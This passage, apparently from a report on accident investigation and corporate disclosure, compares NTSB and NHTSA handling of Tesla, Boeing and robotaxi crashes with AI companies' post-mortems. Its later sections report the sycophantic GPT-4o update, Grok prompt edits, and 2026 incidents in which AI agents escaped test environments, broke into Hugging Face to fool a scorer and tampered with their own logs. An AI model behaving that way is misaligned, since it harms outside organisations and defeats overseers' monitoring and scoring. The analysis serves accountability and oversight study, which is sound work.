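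NHTSA, not Tesla, made the calculation. But it published the result without the number of crashes or miles, so outsiders could not see the problem. To protect Tesla, it then resisted releasing the data. Insurance claims provided a more independent check. The Highway Loss Data Institute, whose results Quality Control Systems cites, found 13% fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled, but no statistically significant change in injury or other types of claims.

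### Gaps in the data on poor visibility

In March 2026, NHTSA finished the preliminary stage of its investigation into Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and similar conditions. It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver until just before impact.

The count of nine may be too low. NHTSA records in its closing summary that Tesla had described "internal data and labeling limitations" that prevented it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes that happened with the system on. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it studied. The problem was in how Tesla sorted data internally, not in failed uploads, so a crash that nobody had labelled correctly could be missing from the count even if the car had uploaded all its data.

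NHTSA also relied on Tesla to assess the remedy. Tesla began working on an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA wrote that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

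Tesla deserves some credit for describing the limitations, since NHTSA could hardly have seen them from outside. The agency moved the case up to an engineering analysis, which often comes before a recall.

### What an outside check needs

Suppose a company gives an investigator a file showing that the driver overrode the system just before a crash. Before relying on it, the investigator needs to know that the file is intact, where it has been, what its entries mean and whether they match what happened on the road.

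To protect the original file, a neutral specialist copies the computer's memory before anyone switches the computer on. The specialist then calculates a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anything in the copy changes. Each side can later recalculate the hash to confirm that it has the same data. In the Key Largo case, this kind of copying succeeded five years after the crash, partly because nothing had overwritten the snapshot.

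A hash cannot show what happened to the data before the hash was calculated. To find that out, the investigator needs a record of everyone who handled the device and what they did to it. Such a record could have settled whether the Tesla technician powered up the Autopilot computer in 2019. The company should also keep a record for its servers, covering access, searches and deletions. With that record, Tesla's manager would not have had to guess how the snapshot disappeared.

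The investigator must then be able to read the file without the company's help, so the format must be published. The company would have to disclose the name, unit and timing of each entry, and what a blank means, but not the software that drives the car. NHTSA treated missing mileage as zero miles, a mistake that a clear definition of that field might have prevented.

Even a perfect copy of a log is wrong if the sensor was wrong, so investigators also need a source that the company does not control. In Spring, Texas, that source was a home security camera, and in Austin it was the cameras on school buses. For fleet-wide statistics, it could be police or insurance records, provided that investigators use them to look for crashes missing from the company's list and not just to confirm the ones already on it.

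Meeting all four conditions would let outsiders verify what the record contains, but not necessarily explain the crash. A short standard log like the one the UN requires could show that the driver had overridden the system. The Key Largo plaintiffs needed to know what the software had detected and planned, which meant reading a much larger file. Manufacturers can reasonably object to publishing such files, because they contain video of bystanders and details useful to competitors. These concerns justify limiting access to investigators and courts, but not letting only the manufacturer read the file.

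## How the NTSB uses a company's help and keeps control of the findings

The NTSB can legally take a company's crash data but often needs the company's engineers to explain it. The agency has about 400 employees to cover aircraft, trains, ships, pipelines and roads, and it cannot keep a specialist in every developer's software. Since the 1960s it has therefore invited companies to join its investigations as parties. A party helps establish the facts but has no say in what the NTSB concludes from them.

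### From the crash site to the Board's vote

The NTSB's legal powers do not depend on a company's cooperation. Part 831 of its rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), lets investigators enter an accident site, take wreckage and records, and question anyone with relevant knowledge. They can issue subpoenas, which a federal court will enforce. The NTSB alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it. The Florida Highway Patrol had no such rule in Key Largo, where it left a Tesla technician to examine the Autopilot computer.

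The NTSB can also publish confidential business information when it needs that information to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause. It must give the company at least ten days' notice. A company that redacts the crash narratives it submits to NHTSA therefore cannot count on keeping the same facts out of an NTSB report.

Fines give the NTSB little leverage over companies. It cannot fine a company for a crash, but it can impose a civil penalty for certain breaches of the law on investigations. The maximum in the 2022 rules was $1,850, about one-fifteenth of what NHTSA can seek for a single day's violation. Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) reported that the NTSB also rarely issued subpoenas and relied on trust instead.

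The investigator in charge chooses the parties. An organisation is eligible only if its employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and it can supply qualified technical staff. No company has a right to take part. Guidance from the NTSB (2024) lists the usual parties, including operators, manufacturers, unions, infrastructure owners and emergency services. The parties to the Austin school bus investigation include Waymo and the school district.

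A party's representative may not be a lawyer or anyone who also represents claimants or insurers. Where practicable, the representative must not have been directly involved in the accident. The NTSB also excludes executives who have no technical knowledge and, except in extremely rare cases, outside consultants. Employees can still bring a lawyer to their interviews, but the lawyer may not add to their testimony or argue for their employer.

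Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids the party to withhold relevant information. The representative also affirms that they are there to help the investigation, not to prepare for a lawsuit. The party gives up any later claim that information it received through the investigation is legally privileged. If it reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the NTSB and hand over the findings. A review like the one Quinn Emanuel wrote for Cruise would have fallen under this rule if Cruise had been a party to an NTSB investigation of the crash.

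An NTSB investigator chairs each fact-finding group, which includes specialists from the parties. Members must report whatever they learn to the chairman at once. Before they leave the scene, they review and sign a shared set of field notes. Members who disagree with a passage still sign, but write their objection next to it. The chairman then drafts a factual report and asks the members to check it, but does not need their consent to finish it.

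The NTSB's group procedure makes it harder for a company to maintain a selective account. At Cruise, a paralegal wrote the reports to NHTSA without learning what more than 100 colleagues knew. In an NTSB group, the engineers who understood the car's movements would have had to report them to someone outside the company, and other parties would have read the notes.

Only NTSB staff do the analysis. Parties may submit proposed findings, probable cause and recommendations, and are expected to send copies to the other parties. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, these submissions go into the public docket with the factual reports. Readers can therefore compare the company's explanation with the evidence and the Board's conclusion, which is rarely possible with a press statement.

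In major cases, the Board's members then discuss the draft report and vote on it at a public meeting. The parties and the victims' families may not address the members at the meeting.

### What a party may say, and when

A party may not publish information from the investigation before the NTSB does, unless the investigator in charge approves. It also may not offer its own opinion or analysis of the accident until the Board has adopted the final report. Within the company, engineers may pass information during the fact-finding to colleagues who need it to fix a safety problem, but they need permission to share it for other purposes, which would include helping the legal department.

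The rule removes most of the advantage of giving a slanted account early, at least once a company has become a party. It does not cover statements the company made before then. Boeing, for example, signed its agreement two days after a panel blew out of one of its aircraft in January 2024, and a robotaxi developer can publish a blog post well within that time.

The restriction also makes silence harder to interpret. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers could treat a seller's silence as bad news. The public can't draw that conclusion here, because a party with good news may also be forbidden to speak. A company with something to hide can cite the restriction as its reason for declining to comment.

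A party can change its product during an investigation if it tells the investigator in charge first. It can also warn the operators who use its products if the NTSB approves the draft warning. The NTSB can also issue urgent recommendations during an investigation, as it did in March 2018, eight days after a sightseeing helicopter crashed in New York.

A separate rule, section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, keeps the Board's report out of trials for damages. People suing over an accident can still try to prove a different cause from the one the Board found, as the Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* explains. They can also obtain the NTSB's factual material.

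The Board's opinion therefore cannot directly cause a company to lose a damages case, but the facts behind it can. An engineer who admits that the software misclassified a pedestrian may be helping the victim's lawyers. Because the law lowers the cost of an unfavourable conclusion more than the cost of revealing an unfavourable fact, C in the disclosure model remains large for the facts that investigators most need from the company.

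The bar does protect the NTSB's work. If jurors could read the probable cause finding, every party would have a stronger reason to fight over its wording, and the Board might come under pressure to write it with the trial in mind.

### Tesla's exit from the Mountain View investigation

Tesla was a party to the NTSB's investigation of the crash that killed Walter Huang in March 2018. In its first post about the crash, on March 27, Tesla wrote that it would share no more details until the investigation was over, according to Fortune. It published more details three days later, after recovering the car's logs. The NTSB said it was unhappy, and Elon Musk replied on Twitter that Tesla would always release "critical crash data affecting public safety immediately".

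The two sides agree that the NTSB then warned Tesla. In a letter to Musk, the NTSB (2018) describes a phone call on April 6 in which its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told him that the agency usually removes parties that break the rules. According to the letter, Musk answered that Tesla wanted to remain a party. On April 10, Tesla issued the statement blaming Huang.

The NTSB and Tesla disagree about how Tesla's role in the investigation ended. The NTSB says it learned of the statement on April 11 and revoked Tesla's status in a phone call that day, because the statement was incomplete, contained analysis and speculated about the cause. Tesla says it "chose to withdraw from the agreement" on Tuesday, April 10, and issued the statement to correct misleading claims about Autopilot. Torque News' *Tesla's Response After NTSB Removed It From Model X Crash Investigation* (2018) includes Tesla's full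 reply.

The NTSB's version has better support. Sumwalt recorded it in a letter the day after the call and put the letter in the public docket. Tesla announced its withdrawal on April 11, and in its reply it did not cite any notice to the NTSB on April 10. But Tesla knew that another statement would probably end its participation, so it is fair to say it chose to leave. The dispute over who ended the arrangement mattered mainly for the reputations of Tesla and the NTSB.

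Tesla's better argument was that the agreement "prevents public release of information for over a year", and the Mountain View investigation did take almost two years. If Tesla had found a fault that other drivers needed to know about, waiting to tell them would have been indefensible. Sumwalt replied that the agreement does not stop a company from acting quickly against a threat to safety. Tesla also used its April 10 statement to argue that Huang was responsible, not to warn drivers of a fault.

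Tesla also accused the NTSB of releasing partial information while stopping Tesla from giving all the facts. The NTSB does publish preliminary facts, and a company may reasonably resent having to stay silent while journalists interpret them. But the NTSB had no product to defend, and its preliminary report in June gave the timing of the warnings, which Tesla had omitted.

Removal hurt Tesla less than it would have hurt most parties. The Express Tribune's *Tesla, NTSB clash over Autopilot investigation* (2018) pointed out that the company might lose early access to the information investigators gathered and have to wait until it became public. But Tesla already had the most important evidence, the car's data, and could now comment freely. The NTSB still expected Tesla to answer requests for data and kept it as a party to two other investigations, including the one in Culver City.

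The NTSB has rarely removed an organization from an investigation. It removed the air traffic controllers' union from one in 2009, and both the delivery company UPS and its pilots' union from another in 2014.

### Boeing's press briefing in 2024

On January 5, 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four bolts were missing. Boeing became a party to the investigation, and by March the NTSB had warned the company about protecting information.

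On June 25, a Boeing executive, Elizabeth Lund, briefed reporters on quality improvements at the company's factory near Seattle. The NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing's chief executive that she had released nonpublic information and speculated about the accident's cause. It also said that some of her statements were "either inaccurate or unknown to the NTSB". Telling reporters something the NTSB didn't know would be more serious than an inaccuracy, because a party to an investigation must share everything relevant with investigators, and should do so before telling reporters.

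According to the letter, Boeing also portrayed the investigation as a search for the person responsible for the work on the door plug. The NTSB objected that it was looking for the probable cause, not someone to blame. The same distinction applies in the Tesla cases. A single worker's mistake would explain the missing bolts, but not why Boeing let the aircraft leave the factory without them.

Boeing apologised in a statement quoted by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *NTSB sanctions Boeing over release of 737 MAX investigation details* (2024), saying that some of its comments, "intended to make clear our responsibility in the accident", had overstepped the NTSB's role. If that was Boeing's intention, the NTSB punished it for something close to candour, though the NTSB's complaint about the search for an individual suggests that the briefing was less straightforward.

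The NTSB considered removing Boeing from the investigation but decided against it. Instead, it cut off the company's access to the information investigators were producing, according to its *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). It said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at a hearing that August, where the company could not question other participants. It also passed details to the Justice Department, which was already investigating Boeing over an earlier deferred prosecution agreement.

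The NTSB's sanction of Boeing was better designed than its removal of Tesla. Boeing lost the main benefit of being a party but kept the obligations, including the duty to share information and the ban on public comment. Expelling Tesla released the company from the rule it had broken.

### Whether parties can steer an inquiry

None of this prevents a party from quietly withholding information. After TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, investigators wanted to know whether equipment near the centre fuel tank could heat the vapour inside it. Boeing told them it had no studies of this, but Salon reported that it did have one. Getting the study released took three years and required efforts by the chairman of a Senate subcommittee and Congress's auditors, as well as a Freedom of Information request. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between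 its commercial and military divisions.

Boeing's explanation may be true, and it resembles Tesla's account of the missing Key Largo data. In both cases, investigators asked the company for a record, the company said it had none, and people outside the investigation then had to find it.

Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator who had led groups of party members, told Salon that he had encountered delays, shading and misleading statements from them "all the time", and that they were preparing for litigation while they served. He worked in private practice by then and may have had an interest of his own, but he was speaking from direct experience.

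Defenders of the system reply that the parties check one another's claims. Norman Mineta, who had overseen the NTSB in Congress, told Salon that every party wants to deflect blame and must convince the others. An airline will challenge a manufacturer that blames its pilots, and the pilots' union will challenge both. Jim Hall, the NTSB's chairman at the time, cited Boeing's discovery that a 737's rudder could jam. Boeing reported the flaw to investigators, although the redesign and refit cost well over $100 million.

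Mineta's argument is weaker for robotaxis. Separate companies usually build an airliner's airframe, build its engines and operate it, and its pilots have a union. A robotaxi developer may design the software, own the car, employ the remote staff and hold the data, so an investigation may include nobody with both the expertise and the motive to challenge the developer's account. The Austin school district can contradict Waymo about what the district's cameras recorded, but not about why the software misread a school bus. After a driver-assistance crash, the driver often has the best reason to challenge the manufacturer, but may be dead and would rarely qualify as a technical party.

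One proposed remedy was to admit experts working for victims' families to the groups. Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer who represented some of the TWA families, asked why the NTSB should listen to potential defendants and not to plaintiffs. Cynthia Lebow, who directed a study of the NTSB at the research institute RAND, feared that admitting these experts would start a rush among lawyers to sign up clients. Including both sides would balance their interests but would also bring the lawsuit into the fact-finding.

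Hall had commissioned Lebow's study, which RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) called the most comprehensive examination of the agency in its 30-year history. The shorter volume, by Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000), concluded that the party arrangement works well in most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation's integrity or appear to damage it.

The researchers also worried about the NTSB's capacity. Lebow had told Congress in 1999 that its staff worked an average of 52 hours a week, compared with 42 in the industry, and that 40% of its most experienced employees reported getting no training. An overworked investigator is more likely to accept a manufacturer's explanation because checking it takes time. Flight International reported that RAND also found the agency "insular" for not using experts at universities and other government bodies.

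RAND recommended strengthening the party process rather than ending it. It wanted fuller statements of cause, modern investigative methods, and better training and facilities. Lebow argued that the NTSB should draw on the Air Force, NASA and universities so that it would depend less on the companies under investigation.

Some parties wanted to contribute to the NTSB's analysis and sign off on it. *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman* describes proposals to allow this. A national aviation commission under Mineta had endorsed the proposals, but Hall opposed them. He argued that the Board's credibility came from its independence, and parties still have no part in the analysis.

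The NTSB began setting up a training academy in 2000, though it is unclear how much RAND's study influenced this. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, from January 2007, records that Congress authorised extra money for the academy but never appropriated it. The report also lists the NTSB's heavy reliance on companies with a stake in the outcome as a continuing concern, along with industry lobbying over the wording of findings. Seven years after RAND's study, some experts were still asking for closer ties between the NTSB and universities and government laboratories.

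The written rules have become stricter since then. The 2010 version of Part 831 allowed the NTSB to remove a party for disobeying instructions or harming the investigation. The version adopted in 2017 also explicitly allows removal for withholding information, and it discourages companies from sending people who were involved in the accident. These changes address RAND's concern about conflicts of interest, but they came 17 years later and do not reduce the NTSB's need for the companies' expertise.

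### Few cases, slow reports and political pressure

*The Party System* puts the NTSB's caseload outside aviation at about 500 accidents a year, while another NTSB page gives about 60, probably because the two pages count different levels of investigation. Even at the larger figure, most crashes involving automation are not investigated under the party system.

Resources and publicity influence which cases the NTSB chooses. InvestigateTV's *Fly By* found that even in aviation, where the NTSB must investigate every civil accident, it left on-scene work to others in roughly one in five fatal crashes over several years. The agency's internal guidance on whether to travel included questions about media coverage and whether a celebrity was on board. A developer whose crash attracts little attention is therefore less likely to face an NTSB investigator at the scene.

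A final report takes one to two years, and in that time the software can change many times and the fleet may grow much larger. Koopman argued that other companies should not wait for the school bus report before checking how their own cars handle buses.

Nobody has to adopt the recommendations either. The NTSB lists 16 from its Williston, Mountain View and Tempe investigations, and marks only three as closed. It addressed nine of the other 13 to federal agencies, including recommendations to require recording of how the automation behaved, set a performance standard for driver monitoring, and make safety assessments mandatory before public testing.

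The page does not give the status of those 13. A recommendation can remain open while the recipient is working on it, and the NTSB can close one without being satisfied. But in March 2026, after the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB was still asking for crash-data recording and performance standards, so its earlier recommendations on those subjects had not produced what it wanted.

The Board is independent of the Department of Transportation, but its five members are political appointees, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party, and at least three must have relevant technical or professional qualifications.

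Federal law permits a president to remove an NTSB member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025, President Trump removed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before the end of his term, and Brown sued. The removal is not known to have changed any finding about an automated vehicle. But members who expect to lose their posts over an unwelcome vote also have a conflict of interest, which the rules for parties do not address.

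### Britain's inspectors

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for specialist inspectors, appointed by the transport secretary, to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles. They can enter premises and demand evidence. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risk, not to establish blame or liability. The role is based on that of Britain's air, rail and marine accident inspectors.

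The Act relies more on legal duties and does not set up a party system like the American one. A company responsible for an authorised vehicle can commit a crime by giving the authorities false information relevant to safety, or by withholding relevant information. This makes the penalty F in the disclosure model much larger than the loss of a seat in an investigation. Inspectors will still need someone to explain the software, and a company can hand over the files they demand without doing much to explain them.

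The inspectors are formally less independent than the NTSB. The transport secretary appoints them and is also responsible for authorising the vehicles, so an inspector may have to criticise a decision made by the secretary's department. Congress separated the NTSB from the American transport department to avoid this conflict. But Britain's air accident inspectors have worked within its transport department for decades, so the arrangement need not prevent critical findings.

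It is too early to compare results. The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations, and the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. Ministers brought forward a permit scheme so that companies could run small passenger pilots from spring 2026. The inspectors do not yet appear to have published an investigation of an automated-vehicle crash.

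## How AI companies report failures outside driving, and what the law requires

No body like the NTSB investigates chatbots. When a chatbot fails, the developer usually holds the internal evidence and may publish the only detailed explanation. After a serious fault, engineers at software companies often publish a post-mortem, a useful technical account of what went wrong, when it happened and why nobody caught it sooner. But the company decides whether to write one and what to include.

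### OpenAI's two accounts of a flattering chatbot

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out that week. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI blamed itself rather than its users, but it did not explain in the post how the update had passed its checks.

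On May 2, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had produced good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results over the testers' impressions, a decision it afterwards described as "the wrong call".

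The second post also explained the training. Developers adjust a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. The company's "early assessment" was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

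Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised the first post as "relatively thin", was delighted with the second and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. He had reason to be, because OpenAI admitted within about a week of the launch that its managers had overruled a correct warning, whereas Ford's critics waited two years to learn about a timer. Outsiders had little chance of discovering the overruled warning themselves.

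However, OpenAI published no test scores and did not reveal how many testers had objected or how much weight each reward signal carried. Users could confirm the flattery from their own conversations, but they had to trust OpenAI's explanation for it. The admission also carried fairly little risk for OpenAI, because it had already withdrawn the update and no regulator could order a recall.

### xAI's explanations of Grok

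Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. Its system prompt is the standing instructions that xAI supplies with every user's message. In February 2025, users discovered that this prompt briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who, the company said, had not yet absorbed its culture. The article's author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, one of xAI's rivals.

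For several hours that May, Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then attributed the behaviour to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, which it said violated its policies. It did not say who made the change.

Both explanations focus on one person's actions, as did Boeing's search for the worker who left out the bolts. One person's edit may explain what Grok wrote, but it doesn't explain why one person was able to change its answers to every user. To its credit, xAI acknowledged in May that someone had bypassed its review process. It promised stricter checks, a 24-hour monitoring team and, most usefully for outsiders, publication of Grok's system prompts.

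Grok failed again on July 8, 2025, when it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) points out that Grok made some of its Nazi references without any prompting, so manipulation by users could not fully explain the failure.

xAI published a much better account late on July 11. It dated the faulty update to about 11 p.m. on July 7 and said that the update had been live for 16 hours. Its engineers had tested the instructions experimentally to find the ones responsible, and xAI printed three of them. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these were outdated instructions that the update had brought back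 unexpectedly.

Outsiders could partly check xAI's account against Grok's published prompts. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, published on July 10, the day before xAI's explanation, Czopek (2025) reported that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That line is not among the three that Engadget quotes from xAI's account. xAI made this edit deliberately and described the other change as an accident. Both may have contributed, but the company's explanation concentrated on the accident. If the outdated lines reached Grok through other code, as xAI wrote, a reader of the public file might never have seen them.

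### Anthropic's post-mortems on Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude complained that its answers were getting worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was quietly saving computing power. The company's dated notices in *Model output quality* (2025) show how its account developed. On September 9 it reported two bugs, one of which had affected "a small percentage" of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 over the previous month. Three days later it added another affected model and said it had found the root causes. It published a post-mortem on September 17.

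By then there were three faults. Anthropic had sent some requests to servers meant for a different kind, a configuration error had corrupted some answers, and a bug in a compiler (software that translates code for a particular chip) had made the model choose worse words. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during the worst hour, on August 31. "A small percentage" may be a fair average for the month, but the 16% figure would have been more helpful to a customer whose work went wrong that day.

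The post-mortem gave dates, models and mechanisms in enough detail for other engineers to criticise it. One commenter noted that Anthropic seemed to have no proper automated test for the compiler bug. An engineer at OpenAI, a competitor, praised the write-up. Users could see from their transcripts that the answers had deteriorated, but not why, so nobody outside Anthropic could test the claim users cared about most: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

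Those transcripts still mattered, because Anthropic's internal checks had failed to catch the faults promptly. The company identified them only after numerous user reports, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. This is not unusual. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

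Much the same thing happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The company's explanation, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, appeared on April 23 and described three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering, to make it faster. It reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made Claude forgetful. It fixed this on April 10.
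- On April 16, it told Claude to keep its answers short. Wider tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic published the faulty instruction word for word, explained why its reviewers had missed the bug, and thanked the users who sent reproducible examples. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) objected that the explanation took seven weeks, and that developers need information while a fault is happening, not just a detailed explanation afterwards. The criticism of the timing is fair, since Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March. Calling the whole episode silent is less fair, because Anthropic had announced the March 4 change in a message inside the product.

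Anthropic also wrote in the post, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Yet it had lowered the reasoning setting on purpose, after its own tests showed that this made results slightly less intelligent and waits much shorter. The sentence is true if "models" means the underlying software rather than the product people were using. Tesla's phrase "earlier in the drive" was accurate in a similar way.

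### When AI agents left their test environments

An AI agent, which carries out tasks using other software, can harm people who never used it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

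| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 8 to 13 | The main part of the attack takes place. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 and 20 | An internal alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible. |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly. |
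| July 29 | Hugging Face publishes its post-mortem. |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and two outside research organisations publish a 91-page analysis. |

OpenAI admitted responsibility only a day after finding the evidence, but its first account was incomplete. By the end of July it had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it had initially reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). OpenAI made this correction itself, even though it was against the company's interest.

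In its August report, OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring had been inadequate and that some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) notes that many of the details were new, although OpenAI had already disclosed or hinted at some of the behaviour. The company left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents, so readers cannot judge how far the task itself encouraged the agents to cheat.

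At OpenAI's request, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' written reasoning. They found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Press accounts had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly. The agents had also tampered with the logs of their own actions.

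Crash investigators may find that a Tesla's log is missing or hard to decode, but they don't suspect that the car altered it. The tampering shows why investigators of an AI agent need records that the agent could not reach. Hugging Face had some because its own servers had logged the intrusion, and Forlini found its post-mortem more technical than OpenAI's.

METR called OpenAI's cooperation "an excellent precedent", and it went further than any of the driving cases in letting outsiders read the raw evidence within weeks. But OpenAI had limited the work to events between July 7 and July 13, so the reviewers could check what the agents had done at the height of the attack but not what the company's staff had noticed beforehand. That omission was important because, according to a letter by US Representative Casar (2026), OpenAI's own report acknowledged that an internal team had seen the agents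 communicating without authorisation in late May and that nobody escalated it.

Casar wrote the letter to Anthropic, which had had similar incidents. Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began to review transcripts of its own tests, covering 141,006 runs. It found three cases in which its models had caused cybersecurity incidents, and disclosed them before the end of July. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. In one case, a model reasoned that its action would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that the environment was simulated.

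Anthropic deserves credit for looking, because no outsider appears to have forced it to disclose these cases. It was less forthcoming when Congress asked for more. Casar complained that it had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions in an August letter, including how often its models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year. Anthropic had also assured him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. As Casar replied, nobody outside the company could evaluate that assurance without the logs. Publishing such logs in full might teach others to carry out the same attacks, which is a good reason not to publish them but no reason to keep them from an independent reviewer. Anthropic committed to a review by METR at the end of August.

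Sometimes an outside tester has evidence of a failure before the developer does. OpenAI disclosed that the UK government's AI Security Institute told it on August 3 about a hacking evaluation, begun on July 25, in which models from OpenAI and another company sometimes went beyond the scope of the test.

### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. Anthropic's models did not cause this failure, but Cathedral and Anthropic described it very differently, even though neither disputes that the agents got in.

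Cathedral listed what its agents had reached. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), drawing on the Washington Post, mentions meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed the access. Without contradicting Cathedral's list, it emphasised that the agents had not reached its source code, users' conversations with Claude, or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the exposed material as limited, though the material included some customers' contact and account details.

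Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the national-security implications of its intrusion and had broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had blocked the access the same day. Timestamps from both companies could confirm or refute that claim, but they could not settle the disagreement about national security.

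Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the breach look small, while Cathedral, a security company, has an interest in making it look large because the story advertises what its agents can do. Cathedral's founders also came from DOGE, the government cost-cutting body associated with Musk, whose own AI company competes with Anthropic. Tangermann (2026) put the Musk connection in the headline, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. A challenger's account therefore needs checking as much as a developer's does. These interests don't make Cathedral's findings wrong, and Anthropic's confirmation of the access is the best evidence that the main finding was right.

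### Palantir and the school in Minab

The dispute over a military strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is much graver, and outsiders can check much less of it. The strike killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. The campaign used Maven, a targeting system with AI features made by the software company Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, excessive reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

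Palantir's statement might be right. Software that correctly processes an old record of a building can still direct a missile at a school, and the people who kept the record or ignored the warnings would then carry most of the blame. But the NTSB's findings on Autopilot also raise the question of whether the software's design encouraged people to rely on it too much. A claim of "no evidence" means little until someone independent has investigated and published their findings. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

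In the driving cases the developer usually held the data, but for the Minab strike the military customer holds much of it and has its own reasons to prefer one explanation over another. Even a supplier may know very little about what happened. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

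### Four sets of reporting rules

Companies wrote nearly all of these accounts by choice. Since 2025, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require reports of the most serious AI failures. The table combines Sidhu and colleagues' summary of the definitions and deadlines with the terms of the laws as adopted. It leaves out the triggers, which need more explanation.

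| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | Article 73, EU AI Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Companies that signed the code and make the most capable general-purpose models |
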